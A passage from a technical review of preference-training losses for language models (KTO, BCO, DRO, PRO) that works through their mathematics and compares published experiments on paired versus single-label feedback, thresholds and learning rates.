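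When training starts, every answer has an implicit reward of 0 and gets the full push of 0.25, so KTO treats right and wrong labels alike. An answer's implicit reward becomes extreme only through what the policy learns from other answers. Suppose one user accidentally gave a thumbs-up to a recipe with eggs that ignored a dietary request, and thousands of others gave a thumbs-down to answers that ignored such requests. As training makes these answers less likely, the mislabelled recipe becomes less likely too, and KTO's upward push on it fades.

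The protection works for isolated mistakes. But if most raters share a bad habit, the policy learns it, and the few careful ratings that contradict it lose their influence.

### BCO treats the implicit reward as a classifier's output

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from an ordinary classifier instead of a theory of gambling. They treat $\sigma(\hat r)$ as the probability that the answer gets a thumbs-up, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, this time with $\beta$ included. Binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a yes/no classifier, is then $-\log \sigma(\hat r)$ for a thumbs-up and $-\log \sigma(-\hat r)$ for a thumbs-down.

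Jung and colleagues prove that this loss is always larger than the DPO loss on the same answers. Take a pair, and let $a = \hat r_w$ and $b = -\hat r_l$. Since $-\log \sigma(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(a+b)}\right)$$

The classifier loss for the winner plus that for the loser is

$$\log(1+e^{-a}) + \log(1+e^{-b}) = \log\left[(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})\right]$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives

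$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-a} + e^{-b} + e^{-(a+b)} > 1 + e^{-(a+b)}$$

because $e^{-a}$ and $e^{-b}$ are positive. The logarithm preserves the inequality, which completes the proof. For the pair in the earlier DPO example, with implicit rewards of 0.069 and −0.069, the DPO loss is 0.626 and the classifier loss is 1.318.

Making the classifier loss small therefore makes the DPO loss small too. The classifier loss also splits into two parts, one for winning answers and one for losing answers. Training can average each part over its own set of answers, so it doesn't need pairs.

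The proof doesn't show that the two losses favour the same policy, and the bound is loose. At the start of training, the classifier loss on a pair is 1.386, twice the DPO loss. The classifier also keeps the unknown term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, because it measures the answers to all prompts from the same zero point. It therefore applies the same standard to hard and easy prompts, as a single threshold on the scores does.

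### Shifting the reward

Jung and colleagues tighten the bound by subtracting a constant $\delta$ from every implicit reward. The difference between winner and loser stays the same, so the DPO loss doesn't change and the bound still holds. The gap between the two losses comes from the extra terms in the product, which are now

$$e^{-(\hat r_w - \delta)} + e^{\hat r_l - \delta}$$

The product of these two terms is $e^{\hat r_l - \hat r_w}$ for any $\delta$. Because both terms are positive and their product is fixed, their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when $\delta = (\hat r_w + \hat r_l)/2$, the midpoint of the two rewards. If the winner's reward is 3 and the loser's is 1, the DPO loss is 0.127, while the classifier loss is 1.362 without a shift and 0.627 with a shift of 2.

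Because unpaired data have no pairs from which to compute a midpoint, BCO sets its reference point $\delta$ to the midpoint between the average reward of all thumbs-up answers and that of all thumbs-down answers, smoothed with a moving average. Jung and colleagues found that, on paired datasets, the classifier loss did clearly worse than DPO without the shift by $\delta$ and about as well with it.

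BCO's reference point $\delta$ can be negative, while KTO's can't go below 0. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that when the learning rate is too high, the implicit rewards of desirable and undesirable answers both fall. If the scaled rewards of the two groups settle around −2.5 and −3.5, BCO's reference point moves to −3. With KTO, nearly all the answers end up on the flat part of its curve, where training barely changes their rewards. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* also credits BCO's reference point with keeping gradients useful for every answer.

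The loss has to average thumbs-up and thumbs-down rewards separately, because a single average drifts toward the larger group. If a batch contains nine thumbs-down answers with a reward of −2 and one thumbs-up answer with a reward of 2, the midpoint of the two group averages is 0, but the average of all ten answers is −1.6. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* describes this drift and keeps a separate running average for each label.

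### Reweighting the thumbs-down prompts

Averaging the two labels separately is valid only if thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers come from the same mix of prompts. Jung and colleagues give the example of a model that writes well and codes badly, so its thumbs-up answers come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-down answers mostly from coding prompts. If training uses these answers without correcting for the imbalance, the two labels differ largely by topic, and the model may move away from its usual answers about code, including the good ones.

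BCO corrects for this by multiplying the loss on each thumbs-down answer by the density ratio $p^+(x)/p^-(x)$, which is how common the prompt is among thumbs-up answers divided by how common it is among thumbs-down answers. Suppose a log has 1,000 thumbs-up answers, 800 about writing and 200 about coding, and 1,000 thumbs-down answers, 300 about writing and 700 about coding. Each thumbs-down answer about writing gets a weight of 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.67, and each one about coding gets 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29. The 300 writing answers then count as 800 and the 700 coding answers as 200, which matches the thumbs-up side.

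Real prompts don't fall into two neat types, so BCO has to estimate the ratio. A small embedding model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression predicts from these numbers whether the prompt came from the thumbs-up collection. Bayes' rule turns the prediction into the ratio:

$$\frac{p^+(x)}{p^-(x)} = \frac{P(\text{up} \mid x)}{P(\text{down} \mid x)} \cdot \frac{P(\text{down})}{P(\text{up})}$$

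Jung and colleagues assume the two collections are the same size, so the last factor is 1. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) keeps the factor. If a log has four times as many thumbs-down answers as thumbs-up answers, leaving out the factor makes every weight a quarter of what it should be. This reduces the influence of the thumbs-down answers if the program averages each label's loss separately. If it adds up the losses over the whole log, the mistake cancels out because there are four times as many thumbs-down terms.

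The estimates can also go wrong. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* cites numerical evidence that classifiers give severely biased ratios when the groups differ in size or hardly overlap. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024) explains that the usual classifier losses prioritize accuracy on small ratios over large ones, although the large ones often matter more. In BCO, the large ratios belong to thumbs-down answers whose prompts look like typical thumbs-up prompts. Raising the predicted probability for such an answer from 0.98 to 0.99 raises its weight from 49 to 99. Jung and colleagues reduce this instability by combining eight regressions trained on different parts of the data.

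Even with a perfect ratio, each complaint about code in the example counts for less than a third of a normal complaint, although the model most needs to improve at code. A developer could instead weight the thumbs-up answers to match the thumbs-down prompts, a variant that Jung and colleagues tried with mixed results. Both versions assume that the two collections differ only in their prompts, so neither corrects for users who rate only very good or very bad answers.

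### How hard each loss pushes

The KTO and BCO gradients share the factor $\beta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so the remaining factors can be compared directly. For a desirable answer with a weight of 1, they are:

| Scaled distance from the reference point | KTO | Classifier loss (BCO) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (the policy has moved away from the answer) | 0.045 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
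| 3 (the policy has moved towards the answer) | 0.045 | 0.05 |

For an undesirable answer, the KTO column is the same and the classifier column runs in the opposite order, before any reweighting.

The losses treat a well-learned answer almost identically but differ on poorly learned ones. The classifier loss pushes the desirable answer at −3 about 20 times as hard as the one at 3, while KTO pushes both equally. If the answer at −3 is the egg recipe with the accidental thumbs-up, the classifier loss strongly reinforces a mistake, while KTO pushes on it only weakly.

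But an answer at −3 may also have a correct label that goes against the rest of the log. Suppose most users dislike it when a model admits that it doesn't know something, and a few users reward it. Those few ratings could be the most valuable in the log, but KTO gives them almost no weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data. A lower $\beta$ widens the curve, so more answers stay on its steep part.

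Theory can't determine which loss is better, because that depends on how many of the labels that the model fits poorly are wrong. Early experimental results conflict. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that replacing KTO's S-curve with the classifier's logarithmic curve lowered the score on a school mathematics test by 11 points, while Jung and colleagues report better results for BCO than for KTO.

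The losses also differ on answers that divide opinion. Suppose 60% of the users who rate a certain kind of answer like it. Under the classifier loss, the predicted chance of a thumbs-up settles at 60%, where the upward and downward pushes balance. Under KTO with equal weights, the 60% outweigh the 40% at every distance, so the net push is always upwards, although it weakens as the curve flattens. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that favouring the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness and could make users' preferences more alike over time.

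The label weights determine how much approval a kind of answer needs to get a net push upwards from KTO. If $P$ is the share of its ratings that are thumbs-up, the net push is upwards when $P \lambda_D$ is greater than $(1-P)\lambda_U$. Suppose a log has ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, and the developer balances the labels by setting $\lambda_D$ to 10 and $\lambda_U$ to 1. Any kind of answer with more than about 9% approval then gets a net push upwards. That is the average approval in the log, so balancing the weights favours answers with above-average approval.

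### Losses that use the score itself

Some losses use a score directly, without a threshold. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO).

DRO minimises a squared error built on the formula behind DPO, in which an answer's reward equals its implicit reward plus the unknown term $\beta \log Z(x)$. If $R$ is the score and $V(x)$ stands for the unknown term, the loss is

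$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\big(R - V(x) - \hat r\big)^2\right]$$

DRO adjusts the policy during training and also has to learn $V(x)$. It can work with a single answer because it estimates this unknown term instead of cancelling it.

Suppose the reference model gives only the two answers to prompt A in the earlier log, which scored 5 and 4, each half the time. With $\beta$ at 1, $V$ is 4.62, and the implicit rewards settle at 0.38 and −0.62. The policy then gives the answer that scored 5 about 73% of the time and the other about 27%. For prompt C, whose answers scored 2 and 1, $V$ is 1.62 and the probabilities are the same. DRO therefore compares each answer with others to the same kind of prompt, much as a threshold at the prompt's own mean would. When each prompt has only one rated answer, the estimate of $V(x)$ has to come from similar prompts.

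The units of the score matter, unlike with a threshold. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy in this example would give the answer scored 5 more than 99.9% of the time. Multiplying the scores by ten would have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

DRO is also the loss most sensitive to wrong scores, because its push grows in proportion to the error. If a judging model gives a 10 to an answer that deserves a 3, as GPT-4 sometimes did in UltraFeedback, the error starts at about 7. The push from the classifier loss can't exceed 1 unless the answer has a larger weight.

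Richemond and colleagues report that DRO did better than KTO. They tested T5 models, an older design that reads the prompt with one half of the network and writes the answer with the other, so this is limited evidence about current chat models. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) points out that DRO treats the whole answer as a single action. A developer who has a score for each step of a solution must therefore add the scores together, and the loss no longer reflects which step went wrong.

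Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, reach a score-based loss by taking DPO apart. They show that DPO's loss, averaged over all possible pairs, has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. One term is

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[s(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

where $s(y)$ is the chance that people prefer $y$ to another randomly drawn answer, minus one half. An answer that wins 80% of its comparisons has an $s$ of 0.3. In this form, DPO already gives each answer a score of its own, and a rating can take the place of $s$ once the developer subtracts the mean. Scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1, −1 and −2. If a prompt has only one rated answer, subtracting the prompt's own mean leaves 0, so a log of single answers needs a mean taken over many prompts.

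The other term keeps the policy close to the reference model by penalising differences between the implicit rewards of two answers, without using people's judgements. When this penalty covers only the two answers in a pair, both can lose probability together without any penalty. Guo and colleagues blame this for a fault often reported with DPO, in which training makes the winners less likely as well as the losers.

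Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) adds an imaginary answer that represents every answer the model could have written except the rated ones. Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the rated answers, so computing it takes almost no work. Suppose the reference model gives two rated answers probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, and training halves both. The probability of the imaginary answer rises from 0.997 to 0.9985, so its implicit reward stays near 0 while those of the rated answers fall. The penalty now reflects this difference. When there is only one rated answer, the imaginary answer serves as the second.

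A coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of this penalty. Guo and colleagues prove that some policy minimizes the loss when $\alpha$ is large enough. Below that level, training may be able to keep lowering the loss indefinitely by moving further from the reference model.

Guo and colleagues tested PRO on the open 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia, using Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO made the answers much longer as training went on, and another model rated them lower. With PRO, length and quality stayed about level. KTO was in between, and its answers more than doubled in length.

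Guo and colleagues then kept only 1% of the desirable answers. With the original $\alpha$ of 2.5, PRO's answers beat the dataset's preferred ones only 5.6% of the time and often consisted of repeated, meaningless tokens. Raising $\alpha$ to 17.5 brought the figure to 57.2%, compared with 53.4% for the full dataset. When they kept 1% of the undesirable answers instead, the figure stayed between 47.8% and 50.6% for every value of $\alpha$. This suggests that training is far more sensitive to $\alpha$ when almost all the ratings are thumbs-down than when almost all are thumbs-up. KTO reached 22.6% with 1% of the desirable answers, but the sweep they report for it varies $\beta$, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues handle such imbalance with the label weights.

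The experiment with scores bears on whether a developer should avoid the threshold altogether. Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback's scores. Using four scored answers per prompt instead of two raised PRO's result on TruthfulQA from 45.9 to 49.5 and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 32.8. Results on two other tests barely changed. PRO matched or beat noise contrastive alignment, an earlier score-based loss, in most of these comparisons.

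Guo and colleagues also trained PRO on UltraFeedback with yes-or-no labels, and scores had no clear advantage. With two answers per prompt, the version that used scores did better on TruthfulQA (45.9 against 42.7) but worse on the three other tests. They didn't design these runs to compare scores with labels, and they may have chosen the settings differently for each. Still, a developer who has a sensible threshold has little reason so far to expect much improvement from switching to a score-based loss.

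One reason may be that scores often carry little information beyond the label. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 judging models scored the same answers ten times each. Even the most consistent models gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. Scores also bunched near the top, and some judges gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to answers marked as rejected. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, gives a finer score that doesn't change between runs. For example, if the judge gives a 7 a 40% chance and an 8 a 60% chance, the score is 7.6.

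### The threshold sets the direction and the reference point sets the size

In both KTO and BCO, the label alone determines the sign of the gradient. With a threshold of 4, an answer that scored 3 is pushed down at every step, whatever the values of $z_0$, $\delta$ and $\beta$. The KTO loss does not determine whether an answer is good, although its language of gains and losses can give that impression. KTO still pushes down a thumbs-down answer whose implicit reward is far above the reference point, but only weakly.

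A mistake in the threshold therefore matters much more than a mistake in the reference point. If KTO's reference point is wrong by 10 and $\beta$ is 0.1, an answer that should be at the centre of the curve is at a scaled distance of 1 from it, and its push drops from 0.25 to 0.20. Moving the threshold from 4 to 5 relabels every answer that scored 4 as bad, which reverses its push. If 4 is the most common score in the log, this is a different training objective. If good answers are becoming less likely, a developer should check the threshold and the learning rate before adjusting the reference point.

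KTO's curve depends on how far the policy has moved, not on the score, so an answer rated 3 and an answer rated 1 get the same weight if they have the same implicit reward and the same label. The curve therefore can't replace dropping or down-weighting answers near the threshold.

Score-based losses don't need a threshold, but they still compare each score with a reference value. PRO uses the mean score, so in a log where the average is 4.2, it lowers the probability of an answer rated 4, whereas a fixed threshold of 4 would raise it. DRO uses $V(x)$ plus the answer's current implicit reward, so the direction of its update can reverse. Once the policy has made an answer likelier than its score justifies, the loss brings the probability back down.

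## Experiments that use the same feedback as pairs and as single labels

To compare paired with unpaired training, researchers train two copies of a model on the same judged answers and give both the same tests. They train one copy on the answers as pairs, usually with DPO, and the other on the answers as single labels, usually with KTO. The loss changes along with the form of the data, so the comparison is only fair if the learning rate and other settings suit both losses.

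In some of these experiments, a computer marked each answer right or wrong before anyone paired the answers. In most, a person or a judging model compared answers, and the researchers then split each comparison into two labels.

### Answers marked right or wrong

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (August 2026) is the newest of these comparisons. Each model generated eight programs for each of 5,018 problems. The researchers ran the programs against the problems' tests and kept at most one passing and one failing program per problem. DPO used pairs of a passing and a failing program. If all eight programs passed or all eight failed, there was no pair, and only KTO could use the remaining program.

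One of the models, DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion parameters, supplied 6,573 programs for training. If every problem contributed at least one program, about 1,555 problems contributed two. In that case, DPO could train on about 3,100 programs and KTO on all 6,573. The two trained models scored within 0.7 percentage points of each other on all seven coding tests and identically on four, so the roughly 3,400 programs that only KTO could use brought no visible gain.

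The results were similar across all four models the researchers trained. KTO won 12 of its 28 comparisons with DPO, lost 8 and tied 8, and the gap never exceeded 2.4 points, which is four problems on HumanEval, a test with 164 short programming problems. When the researchers trained one model with KTO three times, changing only the random seed, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.7 points, so many of the 28 gaps are no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method. The models had also already been fine-tuned a lot, and neither method improved them much. On the hardest BigCodeBench problems, for example, a 3-billion-parameter model went from 10.1% to 11.5% with both methods.

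The weight on failing programs had a much larger effect. In an extended version of KTO that also labels the individual functions in a program, raising this weight from 1 to 2.5 lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 12.7% to 4.9%.

In *Orca-Math*, Mitra, Khanpour and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment of the same type at Microsoft. They fine-tuned Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 200,000 math word problems with solutions by GPT-4 Turbo. The fine-tuned model then wrote four solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 marked a solution as right if its final answer matched GPT-4 Turbo's.

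To build pairs, Mitra and colleagues matched every right solution to a problem with every wrong one. GPT-4 Turbo's own solution always counted as right, so a problem that the small model got wrong four times still gave four pairs. For about 80,000 problems, all four of the small model's solutions were right, so Mitra and colleagues borrowed wrong solutions for each from four other problems. These borrowed solutions are undesirable for the trivial reason that they answer a different question.

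On GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school math problems, the fine-tuned model scored 79.91%. Training with DPO raised the score to 84.23%, and KTO raised it to 85.06%. Mitra and colleagues then had the KTO model write a new set of solutions and trained it further. It scored 84.91% after this round with DPO and 86.87% with KTO. KTO's lead was 11 problems in the first comparison and 26 in the second. Chance moves a score on this test by about a point in either direction, so the first lead isn't evidence that KTO is better, and the second is only weak evidence.

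They also repeated the first round without the 80,000 problems that had only right solutions. KTO scored 85.22%, about the same as before, while DPO fell to 60.73%, about 19 points below the model it started from. A shortage of data can't explain the drop, because 120,000 problems with real pairs remained. It looks more like a training run that went wrong, and a different learning rate might have prevented it. Mitra and colleagues instead attribute KTO's advantage to robustness. Neither version of the experiment trains KTO on the 80,000 problems with their right solutions and no borrowed wrong ones, which is the case that should suit an unpaired loss best.

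Both methods scored 2.27 points lower when GPT-4 Turbo's solution was the only one that counted as right. Training on the model's own correct answers therefore helped equally with pairs and with single labels.

### Comparisons split into labels

The best-known results in favour of single labels come from the KTO paper. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model behind Zephyr for one pass through UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored several answers to each prompt. DPO trained on pairs of answers, while KTO trained on the same answers one at a time, with the winner of each pair labelled desirable and the loser undesirable. In a third run, they kept only one answer per prompt, which halved the data and left no pairs.

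| Test | Starting model | DPO | KTO, all answers | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
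| AlpacaEval 2 (wins against a baseline) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

KTO did much better than DPO on mathematics, puzzles and AlpacaEval 2. The two scored almost the same on exam questions and programming, and on TydiQA, KTO with all the answers did worse than the starting model. KTO's lead on GSM8K, the mathematics test, is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Every GSM8K score in the table is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that Ethayarajh and colleagues used 200 of the problems. If so, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about five points. KTO's score also ranged from 43.0 to 54.0 when they changed $\beta$ or the weight on desirable answers.

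KTO may also have had more training. Ethayarajh and colleagues used a batch size of 32 throughout, and their remarks on memory imply that a batch holds 32 pairs for DPO but 32 single answers for KTO. If so, KTO gets twice as many model updates per epoch. The run with one answer per prompt removes this advantage, and KTO still scored 10 points higher than DPO on GSM8K.

They repeated the comparison with Mistral-7B as the starting point on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. The run with one answer per prompt used 72% less data, so prompts in the full data had between three and four answers on average. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with replies from the dataset. The DPO model won 60.0% of the time, the KTO model 65.2%, and the KTO model trained on one answer per prompt 63.1%. The 90% confidence intervals extend nearly four points on each side, so these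 results don't show that any of the methods is better than the others.

Human judges did rate the KTO model higher than the DPO model. Workers at an annotation company compared 214 answers from each model with the dataset's replies, skipping questions that needed special expertise, such as coding. They preferred the KTO model's answer to the dataset's reply 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time, a statistically significant difference. This is the paper's strongest evidence for KTO, although it comes from one dataset and one training run per method.

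Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested whether KTO was benefiting from the pairs in its data. They trained Llama-7B on a mixture of three preference datasets and randomly discarded desirable answers. In the most extreme run they discarded 90%, which left ten undesirable answers for every desirable one, and they gave each desirable answer a weight of 13.33 to compensate. KTO still outperformed DPO. However, DPO was a weak baseline at this size, because in an earlier experiment in the same paper, with the same three datasets, preference training added virtually nothing to supervised fine-tuning for models with up to 7 billion parameters.

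### Why labels split from pairs are not ratings

In all of these runs on UltraFeedback and OpenAssistant, "undesirable" meant worse than another answer to the same prompt. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are good, independently of one another. Both answers in a pair are then good 64% of the time, but splitting the pair still labels one of them undesirable. So 64% of the undesirable labels go to good answers, whereas accurate thumbs-down ratings would go only to bad ones. In another 4% of pairs, both answers are bad and one is labeled desirable.

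Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, split comparisons from a safety dataset into single labels. Annotators had marked which of two answers to a harmful request was safer, and that answer became desirable. If both answers explained how to break into a computer, the one that added a warning could therefore be labelled desirable. For news articles, the researchers had a large model write new summaries, which they labelled desirable, and they labelled the articles' original reference summaries undesirable. A judging model preferred the new summary in 96.5% of the cases they checked, so the order was usually right. But a user who had seen only the reference summary might well have given it a thumbs-up.

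KTO on split pairs is also closer to paired training than it looks. At the start of training, when every implicit reward is 0, KTO's gradients for the two answers in a pair add up to

$$-0.25\,\beta\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

and DPO's gradient for the same pair is

$$-0.5\,\beta\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

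At the start of training, the KTO and DPO gradients point in the same direction and differ only by a factor of two. They diverge later, when KTO's gradient on each answer starts to depend on that answer's own implicit reward, while DPO's still depends on the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards.

Keeping one random answer from each pair leaves about half of the prompts with their winner and half with their loser, so the average starting gradient still points in roughly the same direction. The run with one answer per prompt therefore shows that KTO doesn't need to see both answers, but not how it would do if nobody had ever compared them.

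A log of users' thumbs differs from split pairs in ways that could hurt KTO. Splitting gives each prompt one desirable and one undesirable answer, so hard and easy prompts have the same share of each label. A real log has the topic imbalance that BCO's density ratio is meant to correct, and has labels only for the answers users chose to rate. The 90% run reproduces only the label imbalance, because Ethayarajh and colleagues dropped answers at random.

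But accurate thumbs would not include the false labels that splitting creates, so KTO could do better on such a log than it did on UltraFeedback. The experiments on split pairs cannot show which effect is larger. The coding and mathematics experiments come closer, since a program that fails its tests is wrong regardless of how the other programs do. In those experiments KTO and DPO performed almost equally, except in the one case where DPO collapsed.

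### Learning rates

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the learning rate, which sets how large a step training takes at each update, affects the result more than any other setting. They also found that KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO, but in their own comparisons they gave every method DPO's default rate. That puts KTO at a disadvantage, so a favourable learning rate can't explain its lead on GSM8K.

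It's less clear that the default rate was good for DPO. The DPO model stayed within 2.2 points of the starting model on all six tests in the table, as an undertrained model would. The table has results for KTO at several settings of $\beta$ and the label weights, but for DPO at only one. A higher rate might have improved both methods, and these results don't show what the gap between them would then have been.

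Later papers differ on the ratio of KTO's learning rate to DPO's. *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on weighting individual tokens, split pairs into labels for KTO and trained it at half of DPO's rate, citing a warning in Hugging Face's library that higher rates degrade KTO training. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) searched over several rates on UltraFeedback and arrived at the same one for all methods. The rates below are in millionths.

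| Source | DPO | KTO | KTO's rate as a multiple of DPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues, recommended for 8 billion parameters | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Mitra and colleagues, first round | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, UltraFeedback | 20 | 20 | 1 |
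| *GAW-PO* | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Karouzos and colleagues | 10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

The best learning rate depends on the optimizer, the batch size and the number of trainable weights, so some of this variation is legitimate. But researchers have little reason to spend computing time tuning methods they hope to beat. The *Regret Minimization* paper used a learning rate of 5 millionths for its own method and 0.5 millionths for all the others in its mathematics runs.

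Results from Karouzos and colleagues show how much the learning rate can matter. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on comparisons from one domain, such as summaries of Reddit posts, and tested the models on that domain and another, such as summaries of news articles. After training on the news summaries from the large model, Llama beat the reference summaries on news 78.5% of the time with DPO and 83.0% with KTO. It had already reached 83.4% after supervised fine-tuning. On Reddit posts, the KTO model also ended up within half a point of its starting score. KTO's learning rate was less than a tenth of DPO's, so KTO may have barely changed the model, while DPO made it worse.

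Karouzos and colleagues trained OLMo for four epochs on comparisons about cybercrime requests, without supervised fine-tuning first, and then tested it on requests about violence. The share of safe answers rose from 48.2% to 76.5% with KTO, but only to 58.1% with DPO. They suggest that KTO's unpaired labels may be the reason. However, the two methods used very different learning rates, so the labels are only one of several possible explanations.

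### Scores and comparisons of the same answers

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA collected both kinds of judgement from annotators, so their data needed no conversion. The annotators read a prompt and two answers, scored each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, and then chose one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They had to choose one unless neither answer was valid.

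Three to five annotators judged most pairs. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these were far apart, and dropped another 22% whose average rounded to a tie. Filtering raised the agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement.

They then trained reward models starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets a prompt right if it gives the better answer the higher score.

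| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Scores for all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Scores for helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

On RewardBench, the reward model trained on helpfulness scores reached 93.0 and the one trained on comparisons reached 92.7, a gap smaller than the half a point or so that a result can move by chance. The comparisons matched the scores only when the loss counted a pair marked "much better" three times as much as one marked "slightly better". A reward model trained only on the winner of each pair, as in ordinary DPO data, was 1.5 points behind the one trained on scores. RewardBench also favours comparisons, because it only tests whether a model rates the better of two answers to a prompt higher, and gives no credit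 for rating both low when both are bad.

The last row of the table shows the reward model trained first on scores and then on comparisons. It beat the model trained on scores alone by only 0.7 points, but the two kinds of feedback might complement each other. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Comparisons record this preference, which the scores miss. The second stage of training helped only when the loss used the strength of the preference. When the loss used only the winner, the result fell from 93.0 to 92.7.

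The scores record how good an answer is in absolute terms. The reward model trained on them gives values between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful), so a developer can set a threshold and discard everything below it. The rewards from the best comparison-trained model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and each can be interpreted only by comparing it with the reward of another answer to the same prompt. A model trained on scores is therefore the natural choice for labelling unrated answers as desirable or undesirable.

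These scores differ somewhat from thumbs-up ratings because the annotators saw both answers while scoring. The gap between two scores correlated strongly (0.90) with the stated strength of preference, but part of that agreement may come from annotators who had already picked a favourite. Annotators who score answers one at a time may be less consistent. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also turned the score gaps into comparisons, but these trained weaker reward models than the comparisons people had made directly.

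*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares two ways of collecting experts' judgements of aesthetic quality, comparisons and scores. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when it came from comparisons, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when it came from scores. Most of the problem with the scores seems to be that experts used the scale differently. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across experts.

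Wang and colleagues also used their data to train chat models, starting again from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. That model scored 55.7 on Arena Hard, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to difficult prompts. Training directly on the comparisons with three versions of DPO lowered the score to between 52.6 and 52.9, although all three versions did better than the starting model on two other tests. Reinforcement learning with their best reward model raised the score to 58.6 with proximal policy optimization and to 85.0 with a simpler algorithm called REINFORCE. REINFORCE also made the answers about 27% longer, and judging models tend to rate longer answers higher, but the trained model did about as well as GPT-4o on a test that corrects for length. The reward model had learned from both the scores and the comparisons and could judge new answers as the chat model wrote them, so this experiment can't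 show how much of the gain came from the scores or from the comparisons.

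## Experiments on thresholds, missing labels and mismatched prompts

Some experiments start from scores or unrated text, which brings them closer to a real log of ratings than experiments on split preference pairs.

### BCO on scored answers

Jung and colleagues at the Korean company Kakao tested BCO on UltraFeedback's scores in the 2024 version of their paper. They built three datasets, each with answers from only one model: Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 with 70 billion, or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and any lower score as a thumbs-down. Each dataset resembles the log of a deployed product, which contains only that product's answers and no pairs.

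This threshold makes the label depend on the type of task. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to chat-style prompts split fairly evenly between the two labels, but its answers to question-answering prompts and to FLAN prompts (older language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions) received far fewer 5s. Those tasks are therefore overrepresented in the thumbs-down data, an imbalance that BCO's reweighting of thumbs-down prompts should correct.

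Jung and colleagues trained two models, StableLM 2 with 1.6 billion parameters and Mistral 7B, on each dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge. In all six combinations of model and dataset, BCO did better than the same loss without reweighting. KTO did not improve StableLM on either of the Llama datasets. KTO may have been undertrained, because every method used the same learning rate, one millionth, and Ethayarajh and colleagues advise a higher rate for KTO than for DPO.

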